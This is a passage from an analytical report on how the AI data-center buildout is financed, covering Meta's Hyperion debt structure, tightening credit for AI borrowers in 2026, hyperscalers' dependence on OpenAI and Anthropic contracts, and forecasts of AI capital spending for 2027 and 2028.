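Van Nieuwerburgh's main example, Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, has a much stronger tenant. Meta set up a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl and kept a 20 percent stake. According to 许's account of Van Nieuwerburgh's work, the venture's special-purpose vehicle, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion against assets worth about $30 billion. Debt funds about 90 percent of the project. If the campus lost about 10 percent of its value, the owners' stake would be worthless, and the lenders would bear any further loss.

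The project's expected income is about 1.15 times what it owes its lenders, so a fall of more than 13 percent would leave too little to pay them in full.

Meta signed five consecutive four-year leases and can leave when any of them ends, whereas lenders usually want a single long lease. To make up for this, Meta gave a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay if the campus is worth less than an agreed amount when it leaves. The lenders can therefore expect to get their money from rent if Meta stays and through the guarantee if it leaves.

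Neither promise appears as a debt on Meta's balance sheet, a gap Van Nieuwerburgh calls a "probability vacuum." Under the accounting rules, as he describes them, a company records an obligation of this kind only if it is at least 70 percent likely. If Meta were 60 percent likely to renew and 40 percent likely to leave, neither outcome would reach that threshold, so Meta would record neither obligation even though one of the two must happen.

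Meta's ability to pay matters more to Hyperion's lenders than the accounting does. If demand for AI collapsed, the campus would lose value and Meta might leave, but Meta would still have advertising income to pay the guarantee.

A frontier AI firm in Meta's place could not offer the same protection. OpenAI or Anthropic would most likely abandon a data center because too few people were paying for AI. The firm would then be short of money, so its guarantee would be worth little just when the lender lost its tenant. The data center would also lose much of its value, because it would be hard to rent to anyone else.

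That is why lenders want Google or Broadcom involved. The arrangement is reasonable, but it doesn't spread the risk much. Both companies make money from the same chips, so a collapse in AI demand would hurt their businesses just when lenders were asking them to pay.

### Credit tightened in the autumn

Lenders became much more careful soon after Epoch AI published its optimistic analysis in August. Global AI-related debt issuance, which includes the bonds companies issue and the loans they take out for AI projects, fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. *The debt-fueled AI boom is cracking* (Mills, 2026) reported these Financial Times figures in October. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, confirmed that his bank was tightening credit, and Mills says banks were pulling back to avoid concentrating their lending too heavily.

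Lenders had shown the first signs of caution in the summer, even toward the strongest borrowers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Amazon had to offer up to 0.21 percentage points of extra interest on the longest-dated part of a $25 billion bond sale. Alphabet made a smaller concession in August, according to CTV News (2026). Even if it applied to the full $25 billion, the extra 0.21 points would cost Amazon only about $53 million a year.

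Weaker borrowers had a much harder time in October, when the yield on one of CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15 percent. A bond's yield rises as its price falls, so a yield that high suggests that investors doubted they would get all their money back. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) explains that CoreWeave leases its data centers for 15 years or more but rents the computing to customers such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta for shorter periods. It could therefore owe rent for years after its customers have left. CoreWeave's chief executive called the market's reaction irrational.

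Oracle's case bears more directly on the prediction. About $18 billion of bank loans for a campus in New Mexico fell to prices that suggest trouble. Oracle is the tenant, but it is building for Stargate, OpenAI's data-center program. The lenders were apparently worried about OpenAI even though Oracle's credit was supposed to spare them that worry, perhaps because so much of Oracle's future revenue depends on OpenAI.

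By late 2026, lenders charged very different rates depending on who had promised to pay:

| Debt | Main protection for the lender | Interest rate or yield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's chips, A2 tranche | Anthropic's rent, the racks and Broadcom | 5.75 percent |
| Investment-grade bonds of US data-center developers, October | The project and its tenant | Up to 7.2 percent |
| Lake Mariner | Fluidstack's rent, the buildings and Google | 7.75 percent |
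| Anthropic's chips, junior tranche | Anthropic's rent and what is left of the racks | 8.5 percent |
| A CoreWeave bond, October | CoreWeave's promise alone | Above 15 percent |

The 7.2 percent figure comes from 董 (2026), *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录*. The rates aren't perfectly comparable because lenders agreed to them at different times and for different periods. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far larger than timing is likely to explain.

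Lenders had not always made such distinctions. *Financing the AI boom* found that private credit funds were charging AI companies about 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate, compared with 6.1 points for other borrowers. The paper suggested that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating the profits. The distinctions lenders made in the autumn look partly like a correction for having underestimated the risk.

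### Whether lending recovered

Lending recovered in November. Companies had issued $80 billion of AI-related debt that month by November 29, more than in any other month of 2026 except June, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元* (2026). The total for the year had reached $599 billion, compared with $226 billion in all of 2025. The June figure in the same data, $115 billion, is close to the Financial Times' $113 billion, which suggests that the two series measure roughly the same thing.

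October's total must have been below $80 billion, because only June's was higher than November's. It could have been anywhere from about September's level to well above it.

September's drop in bond issuance was probably less alarming than it looked, because a few huge deals dominate the monthly totals. One Amazon bond sale in July was larger than all of September's issuance. Borrowing also varies by season, and a Morgan Stanley banker quoted by 董 expected it to be heavy in November because that is normally one of the busiest months for corporate debt.

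Lenders had also been nervous before. Oracle's bonds lost almost 5 percent in about two months in the autumn of 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Investor angst over Big Tech's AI spending spills into bond market* (2025). Lenders still lent more to AI projects in 2026 than in any previous year, so a bad month is weak evidence that the boom is ending.

But the November total doesn't show that weaker borrowers are back, because investment-grade companies issued most of the debt in these figures. Amazon has sold about $63 billion of bonds in 2026, and Alphabet $45 billion, according to 中财网's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建* (2026). Investors now look more closely at whether a project will be finished, how well the lease protects them and what they could sell if the tenant left. This still favors companies like Amazon, while a developer whose main customer is OpenAI has to do more to reassure investors.

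The totals also depend on what gets counted. EconoTimes reports a Federal Reserve measure that had passed $680 billion by October. It covers public deals and some private securities sold to large institutions, but leaves out other private placements. Neither total includes the more than $1 trillion of leases that the Fed says have yet to begin. A measure of whether lending to frontier AI firms' suppliers is rising or falling would be more useful for the 2027 prediction than either total, but nobody seems to publish one.

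Matt Brill, who runs North American investment-grade lending at the fund manager Invesco, argues in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026) that credit may determine how fast the whole buildout goes. That seems right for specialist cloud firms such as Nebius, whose chief executive says it has raised perhaps 20 percent of the roughly $250 billion it needs for five planned gigawatts.

### Cancellation, delay and renegotiation

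If investors and lenders don't provide enough, the remaining way to close a funding gap is to pay suppliers less, or later.

Commitments are easiest to cancel when the supplier has missed its own deadline, and some of Anthropic's depend on the supplier delivering first. Parekh notes that Anthropic can cancel its $45 billion deal with the specialist cloud firm Nscale if a large project in West Virginia falls behind. Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August and planned nearly 500,000. By mid-October, there was no sign that Anthropic had used its right to cancel.

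Microsoft pulled out of a plan to be the main customer at Nscale's first British data center, according to a Telegraph report that Parekh cites. The local grid wasn't expected to supply power there until the 2030s, so a shortage of electricity seems a better explanation than a shortage of cash. Nscale said its relationship with Microsoft had not changed.

Delays are far more common. The data firm RegLayer counted at least 47 large data-center projects that were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026. Many faced local opposition or a lack of grid power. A lack of funding can also delay projects. SB Energy is a developer controlled by the Japanese investment company SoftBank and backed by OpenAI. It has $430 billion of future revenue under contract, mostly from OpenAI, but needs $174 billion to build what it has promised. It has yet to complete a data center and has put its stock market listing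 on hold.

Tighter credit could make the 2027 prediction less likely to come true. If SB Energy can't borrow enough to build on time, OpenAI won't owe the rent yet, so its bill will fall. The prediction would then look wrong, but a supplier running out of money would be a poor sign for the industry.

In 2026, neither firm seems to have publicly asked a supplier to accept lower or later payments because it was short of cash. This is weak evidence that they haven't renegotiated, since the two sides could easily disguise a concession.

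Suppliers have little reason to make concessions while computing is scarce. Suppose a frontier AI firm owes a supplier $10 billion a year and asks to pay $7 billion. If other customers would pay $12 billion for the same chips, the supplier should refuse, and the firm could probably solve its problem by subleasing the chips. If demand has fallen and the chips would bring in only $5 billion elsewhere, the supplier is better off accepting $7 billion than losing the customer. Renegotiation is therefore most likely in a glut, when subleasing would no longer cover what the firm owes and nervous investors may be unwilling to help. The lower payments would probably keep the AI firm in business, but the supplier would have $3 billion a year less to repay its own lenders.

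## Why Mint tied the prediction to slower AI spending

In October 2026, Mint connected the 2027 prediction with slower AI spending. Mint's reasoning is unconfirmed, so this explanation is reconstructed from forecasts that banks and economists published around the same time. The simplest connection is through suppliers. If a supplier expects to collect $7 billion a year from a customer instead of $10 billion, it has less reason to build another data center for that customer and will find it harder to borrow for one.

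OpenAI and Anthropic account for a large part of the hyperscalers' backlog. The hyperscalers build data centers to fulfill those contracts, and both they and their landlords borrow on the expectation that the contracts will be paid. If investors come to doubt that the two firms can pay, it becomes harder to justify as much construction and debt, so planned spending falls. The size of the backlog is fairly easy to establish, but the effect on construction is much less certain, partly because spending could slow for other reasons at the same time.

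### How much the hyperscalers depend on two customers

OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle is about 45 percent of Oracle's $664 billion backlog. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI also made up about 45 percent of its $625 billion backlog, which fits the $250 billion commitment listed in Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026). Anthropic had promised Microsoft another $30 billion in November 2025.

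The shares for Google and Amazon are rougher estimates. Google's cloud backlog was $462 billion in the spring, according to Briefs' *Wall Street Now Sees Big Tech AI Spending Top $1 Trillion* (2026). Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud was $121.3 billion in November, or 26 percent of the spring backlog. If Google's backlog has kept growing, the current share is lower. Amazon's $38 billion contract with OpenAI was about 16 percent of its $244 billion backlog at the end of 2025, but that share excludes Anthropic, which also rents a lot of computing capacity from Amazon.

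| Supplier | Backlog | Known commitments | Share of backlog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | $664 billion | OpenAI, $300 billion | About 45 percent |
| Microsoft | $625 billion at the end of 2025 | OpenAI, about 45 percent by Microsoft's count; Anthropic, $30 billion | About 50 percent |
| Google's cloud | $462 billion in spring 2026 | Anthropic, $121.3 billion in November | About 26 percent |
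| Amazon's cloud | $244 billion at the end of 2025 | OpenAI, $38 billion | At least 16 percent |

The dates don't match, but the table implies that the two firms account for at least a third of the combined backlog of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Ed Zitron, who writes Where's Your Ed At, estimates about half. *AI is slowing down* (June 2026) put Anthropic's commitments to those three companies at $330 billion and OpenAI's commitments to all its suppliers at more than $770 billion, which together make the $1.1 trillion he uses elsewhere. But OpenAI's total almost certainly includes the Oracle contract, so dividing all of it by the three companies' backlog would overstate how much they depend on the two firms. A range of a third to a half seems safer.

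*The economics of the AI boom* gives a larger total for OpenAI, $1.15 trillion, but that includes about $350 billion promised to Broadcom. Broadcom supplies chips and is not a hyperscaler, so that money isn't part of the hyperscalers' backlog.

### Oracle's exposure to OpenAI

Oracle has the least room for error of the five hyperscalers. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Oracle had negative cash flow of $23.7 billion in the fiscal year that ended in May, nearly $130 billion of debt, and $260 billion of lease commitments for AI projects that had yet to begin. Much of this is for OpenAI. Zitron wrote that Oracle's existence depends on OpenAI keeping its promise.

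He is a hostile critic, but the sums are large enough to take the worry seriously. If OpenAI negotiated a 30 percent discount on a bill of about $60 billion a year, Oracle would receive $18 billion less a year, equal to about three-quarters of its cash shortfall in the last fiscal year.

The lengths of the contracts make this worse. In December 2025 Oracle disclosed that its new data-center leases typically run for 15 to 19 years, while OpenAI's contract lasts about five, so Oracle will still owe rent for a decade or more after it ends. Before signing another lease, Oracle has to judge whether OpenAI can pay for the current contract and whether OpenAI or someone else will want the space in the 2030s. If OpenAI struggles to pay in 2027, both will look less likely.

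Microsoft, Google and Amazon could absorb a similar loss more easily because they have large businesses that don't depend on AI firms. Google also expects about half of its backlog to become revenue within two years. That is roughly $230 billion, some of it from Anthropic, so Google will find out fairly soon how good its contracts are.

### Why the hyperscalers need the 2027 bills to be large

The payments that may exceed OpenAI's and Anthropic's cash flows are income for the hyperscalers. Goldman Sachs strategists estimate that the five hyperscalers need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year over the next few years to break even on their spending, according to 东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing bill for 2027 is between $159 billion and $212 billion, or 53 to 71 percent of that amount.

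Some of the money will go to other suppliers, such as SpaceX and CoreWeave, but the hyperscalers can hardly reach $300 billion soon unless OpenAI and Anthropic pay most of what they owe. A hyperscaler's shareholders should therefore worry if the 2027 bills are small, or if they are large and OpenAI can't pay them.

Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings, economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, were gloomier than Goldman. Peck (2026), in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, reports that they found a gap of nearly $1 trillion between what the five hyperscalers and SpaceX have spent since 2024 and what those companies have earned from AI. Chips lose their value after about five years, so the companies have limited time to earn the money back. The calculation also assumes that the cost of capital won't rise much, although interest rates are already rising.

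As Peck summarizes their finding, the companies' AI revenue would have to grow three- or fourfold every year for about ten years. This can't be literally right, because tripling every year for ten years multiplies revenue by about 59,000. Companies starting with a combined $100 billion a year would end up with $5.9 quadrillion a year, roughly 50 times the world's economic output.

Bernstein and Cummings probably meant that revenue has to reach three or four times its current level next year and stay there for a decade. If the hyperscalers now earn $75 billion to $100 billion a year from AI, that would be around $300 billion a year, which is much closer to Goldman's estimate. This is still a very steep rise for one year, but OpenAI's computing bill could more than triple in 2027 if Groundbreaker's estimate is right.

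Cummings told Axios that he expects AI to produce trillions of dollars in profits, but too late to justify the current pace of investment. Goldman also expects the companies to earn a return eventually. The disagreement is mostly about timing, which matters a great deal because the chips wear out in five years and the lenders want regular payments.

### What Wall Street expects for 2027 and 2028

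In September, Goldman forecast that the five hyperscalers' spending would rise by more than 50 percent in 2027, to $1.2 trillion. Wall Street's consensus was $1.1 trillion. Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us* describes a consensus forecast that spending will double from about $1 trillion in 2026 to $2 trillion by 2030, with growth slowing sharply in 2027.

JPMorgan expects AI spending to slow later. It forecasts that AI-related capex will nearly double in 2027, to $1.4 trillion, and then level off from early 2028, according to 中财网's *摩根大通：2027年AI债融资4500亿后进入平台期* (2026). 张真's *AI资本开支狂飙进入尾声？摩根大通预警* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects the cloud companies' capex to grow only 12 percent in 2028.

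The research firm Capital Economics is the most pessimistic. Its chief economic adviser, Vicky Redwood, expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and fall by about 10 percent in 2028, as 新浪财经's *凯投宏观：AI投资明年将放缓，2028年恐下滑10%* (2026) reports.

| Forecaster | What the forecast covers | 2027 | 2028 and later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldman Sachs | Five American hyperscalers | Up more than 50 percent to $1.2 trillion | Not given |
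| Analysts' consensus, as Apollo describes it | Hyperscalers | Growth slows sharply | About $2 trillion by 2030 |
| JPMorgan | AI-related capex across the industry | Nearly doubles to $1.4 trillion | Roughly flat from early 2028 |
| Morgan Stanley | Cloud companies | Not given | Up 12 percent in 2028 |
| Capital Economics | AI investment | Slower growth | Down about 10 percent in 2028 |
| TrendForce | Nine American and Chinese cloud companies | Up 60 percent to more than $1.5 trillion | Not given |
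| Entext | Large AI cloud companies | Up about 25 percent | Not given |

The TrendForce figures, from Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, cover nine companies, including ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. That alone makes the total larger than Goldman's. The forecasts also start from different levels of 2026 spending. Most estimates for the five American companies are near $800 billion, while Apollo's consensus starts from about $1 trillion. JPMorgan's forecast that spending will nearly double to $1.4 trillion implies a starting point of a little over $700 billion. From $800 billion, reaching the same total would be growth of 75 percent.

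Mint's article appeared in October, so it couldn't have used the forecasts that JPMorgan and Capital Economics published in November. In the early autumn, Wall Street broadly expected AI spending to grow more slowly, but still to rise by hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

### Slower growth is different from a fall

The hyperscalers' capex rose from about $400 billion to $800 billion in 2026. If it rises to $1.2 trillion in 2027, growth will drop from 100 percent to 50 percent, but it would be misleading to call that a retreat, because the companies will have added the same $400 billion as the year before.

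The forecasts for 2028 are easier to compare if they all start from Goldman's $1.2 trillion for 2027:

| Change in 2028 | Spending in 2028 | Change from 2027 | Compared with $800 billion in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up 12 percent | $1,344 billion | +$144 billion | 68 percent higher |
| Flat | $1,200 billion | None | 50 percent higher |
| Down 10 percent | $1,080 billion | −$120 billion | 35 percent higher |

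Even after the fall, spending would be well above its 2026 level. A 10 percent fall from $1 trillion in 2027 would leave $900 billion, though Capital Economics would presumably use a lower 2027 figure, since it expects growth to slow.

JPMorgan's longer forecast also shows a plateau. The bank expects the industry to spend $7 trillion building 151 gigawatts of data centers from 2027 to 2031. That averages $1.4 trillion a year, the same as its figure for 2027. The implied cost is about $46 billion a gigawatt, close to what Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion would be after rising 4 percent a year for a few years.

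Even a plateau in AI spending can hurt suppliers. A chip company whose sales have doubled every year will have hired staff and built factories on the assumption that growth continues, and its share price will reflect the same assumption. Level sales would be a shock even if customers were still spending at record levels. Fortune also reported a warning that if hyperscalers slowed their spending, many borrowers further down the supply chain could struggle to repay their debts.

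JPMorgan's account of the financing helps explain why several forecasts expect spending to slow in 2028. Developers raise money well before they spend it, so much of what they borrow in 2027 will pay for construction in 2028. If OpenAI had trouble paying its bills in the middle of 2027, lenders would become more cautious that year, but most of the effect on construction spending would come a year later.

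### Analysts have predicted a slowdown before

Forecasts of AI capex for 2027 have risen quickly. In January 2026, Goldman expected AI capex of $539 billion in 2026, up 36 percent, and $629 billion in 2027, up another 17 percent (Fortune, 2026). Capex in 2026 is now heading for about $800 billion, and Goldman's September forecast for 2027 was almost double its January one.

By June the consensus forecast for tech giants' capital spending in 2027 was $920 billion, according to 龙 in *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*, which implied growth of 22 percent after 84 percent in 2026. Goldman called this far too cautious, and by September the consensus had reached $1.1 trillion. So for most of the year analysts expected a sharp slowdown in 2027 but kept postponing it.

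In August, a Barron's analysis republished as Dow Jones' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* found that analysts were raising their hyperscaler forecasts at historic rates. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that capex plans were revised up by 131 percent between May 2025 and May 2026. Revisions this large are a good reason to distrust any precise forecast of when the boom will slow, including those for 2028.

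In June, Goldman got its $1.1 trillion by assuming that new AI investment would reach 2 to 3 percent of GDP, as investment in railroads and cars once did. It based its most optimistic case, $1.4 trillion, on how much cash the hyperscalers generate and how much more investors in investment-grade bonds could lend. This method had little to do with whether customers could pay, so its forecast can be right about 2027 without revealing a payment problem at OpenAI.

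Redwood's forecast rests more directly on revenue. She calculates that AI revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030, or about 78 percent a year for four years, to justify the hyperscalers' plans. She thinks this is possible, but only if existing companies and jobs are disrupted much faster than they have been so far. Of these forecasts, hers is closest to the link Mint drew, although her calculation covers all outside customers and not just two AI firms.

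### Other reasons for spending to slow

Paul Krugman, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, also linked Van Nieuwerburgh's work to a forecast of slower spending. In *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?*, published on October 29, Krugman (2026) predicted that the projected buildout won't happen. He expects companies to postpone or cancel many of the announced projects because of a lack of financing and public hostility to data centers.

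His financial argument overlaps with the 2027 prediction. He doubts that frontier companies will earn enough to justify their costs, mainly because cheaper Chinese models are good enough for many customers, and he thinks lenders have begun to notice. His political argument, which doesn't depend on AI firms' costs, is that public opposition is making large data centers harder to build. Polls show that most Americans oppose data centers near their homes, and almost as many oppose them anywhere in the country. More local governments are refusing the permits that giant sites need, and New York State has introduced a one-year moratorium on large new data centers.

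Politics has become a bigger obstacle since the November elections. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) appeared alongside news that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, wants to pause new data-center construction. Before the vote, Oxford Economics had named Texas among the states whose elections would matter most to the buildout, though it considered a nationwide pause unlikely.

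The causes are hard to separate, as Oracle's New Mexico campus shows. The price of its bank loans fell in the autumn, and one explanation is worry about OpenAI, the site's intended user. But regulators had also repeatedly refused permits for the gas pipeline that would power the campus, and Oracle has cited force majeure (events outside a company's control) to protect itself. A lender could therefore want to sell the loans even if it was certain that OpenAI would pay.

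The best way to tell the explanations apart is to see which projects stop. Doubt about whether OpenAI and Anthropic can pay should mostly affect the capacity that Oracle and the specialist cloud firms plan to build for them. Power shortages and local opposition should also affect Meta, which builds largely for its own use. If Meta cut its plans as much as Oracle did, doubt about the two AI firms would be a poor explanation.

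The largest companies haven't cut their AI spending so far. In late October, Alphabet's shares fell about 12 percent, their worst day on record, after its negative cash flow worsened. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Meta and Amazon still kept to their massive spending plans, and that Microsoft said its capital spending would accelerate. Specialist cloud firms may have to spend less, though.

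This pattern partly supports the link between the prediction and slower AI spending. Doubts about whether OpenAI and Anthropic can pay have already lowered share prices and made credit more expensive for weaker suppliers. They haven't yet reduced the hyperscalers' planned construction, and may not while the hyperscalers can raise money elsewhere. Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares, and Microsoft raised $25 billion from bonds, the same week Alphabet's shares fell.

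### Whether a slowdown would prolong the boom

Several economists would welcome slower spending. Ed Yardeni, a veteran market analyst, told clients in October that the financial, physical and political limits on the boom are "healthy for the durability of the AI boom." When capital is scarce, investors choose projects more carefully, so companies are less likely to build data centers that nobody needs. Yardeni expects the hyperscalers to keep their access to financing because their balance sheets are strong.

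Krugman is much more pessimistic about the industry but reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks lenders and angry residents may stop investors from wasting far larger sums, and slower building might let the bubble deflate instead of bursting. Advisor Perspectives argued in June that physical limits would slow and prolong the boom. It expected the hyperscalers to need more outside money after 2027.

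The argument works best if spending slows because of limits on supply. If a lack of electricity holds back construction, the data centers that do open will be scarce and busy, and OpenAI and Anthropic will find it easier to sublease capacity they don't need. If spending slows because customers won't pay, scarcity can't help much, because there would be less demand for existing chips as well as fewer new ones.

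A gradual slowdown also requires calm investors. On November 5 the main index of American chip stocks fell 12.25 percent, its worst day since March 2020, leaving it more than a third below its June peak. In *Dead Load*, Rastogi (2026) argues that the gap between commitments and cash flow makes this fall a different kind of warning. He disagrees with optimists, who treated it as a test that would strengthen the boom if the boom survived. The fall shows that expectations about AI spending can change much faster than the spending itself, though one day's trading can't settle who is right.

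### Effects on the wider economy

GDP growth depends on the change in spending rather than its level. If AI investment rises from $800 billion to $1 trillion in 2027, it adds $200 billion to demand, about 0.6 percent of an economy of roughly $32 trillion. If it then falls by 10 percent in 2028, it subtracts $100 billion, or 0.3 percent. Its contribution to growth would drop by about 0.9 percentage points between the two years, even though spending in 2028 would still be higher than in 2026.

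Most of this swing won't show up in American output, because much of the equipment comes from abroad. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. If a company cancels an order for $10 billion of Taiwanese servers, American investment and imports both fall by $10 billion, and GDP stays the same.

This helps explain why Capital Economics expects so little damage in the United States. Neil Shearing, its group chief economist, estimates that a pullback could take about 0.3 percentage points off American growth. Redwood's estimate for 2028 is 0.1 points. Their colleague Stephen Brown thinks a recession is unlikely if demand for AI services holds up, because developers will want to finish what they have started and technology firms haven't hired many people they could lay off.

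The stock market is a bigger risk because people who own shares spend less when prices fall. Capital Economics expects the S&P 500 index of large American companies to end 2027 about 17 percent below its early-October peak (Ma, 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*). Brown lists weaker consumer spending among the ways a pullback could become more serious.

Asian economies that make the equipment have more to lose. The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office, which monitors Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, estimates that the region's economy would grow only 2.5 percent in 2027 if growth in global AI investment returned to its 2024 pace (高雅, 2026, *AI拉升全球经济，脆弱临界点又在哪？*). Apart from the pandemic, that would be the weakest growth since the Asian financial crisis of 1997. The office had forecast 4.1 percent for 2026. In a harsher scenario, where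 AI disappoints and investors retreat from all kinds of risky assets, the International Monetary Fund estimates that the world would lose about 1.2 percent of its output over two years.

A slower buildout would also have some benefits. Data centers compete with phone and computer makers for chips, which pushes up prices for consumers. Oxford Economics expects that a slowdown would ease this pressure and lower long-term interest rates, making borrowing slightly cheaper for everyone, including the hyperscalers.

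### How slower building changes the AI firms' bills

A slowdown would also affect the 2027 prediction, because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly start paying when capacity opens. If each firm's computing bill rises by a fixed amount each quarter, Anthropic's would rise by about $1.4 billion and OpenAI's by $2.6 billion to $5.9 billion, depending on whether OpenAI's total for 2027 is $79 billion or $132 billion. At those rates, if every new site opened three months late, the two firms would owe $16 billion to $29 billion less in 2027, or 10 to 14 percent of their combined bill.

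Slower AI spending could make the prediction Mint tied it to less likely to come true, because an early enough slowdown would push part of OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2027 bill into later years.

The usual construction time makes that conflict less likely. A site that opens in 2027 was probably under way by 2025, so a cut to new projects in 2028 would reduce the bills for 2029 and 2030 but come too late to change the 2027 bill. A hyperscaler can cut somewhat faster by finishing a building and delaying the chips, which make up about two-thirds of a campus's cost. Even so, companies would have to make those cuts in the first half of 2027 to affect that year much, and almost every forecast shows spending still rising then.

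Slower spending could also make the funding gap harder to cover. OpenAI has raised more than $170 billion by selling shares, and *The economics of the AI boom* counts $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia in that total. Hyperscalers that are short of cash have less to invest in their customers. JPMorgan expects the AI industry to need $2.9 trillion of equity over the next five years because debt investors are close to their limit, and it expects most of it to come from companies' own cash flow. The hyperscalers' cash flow depends partly on whether OpenAI and Anthropic pay their bills.
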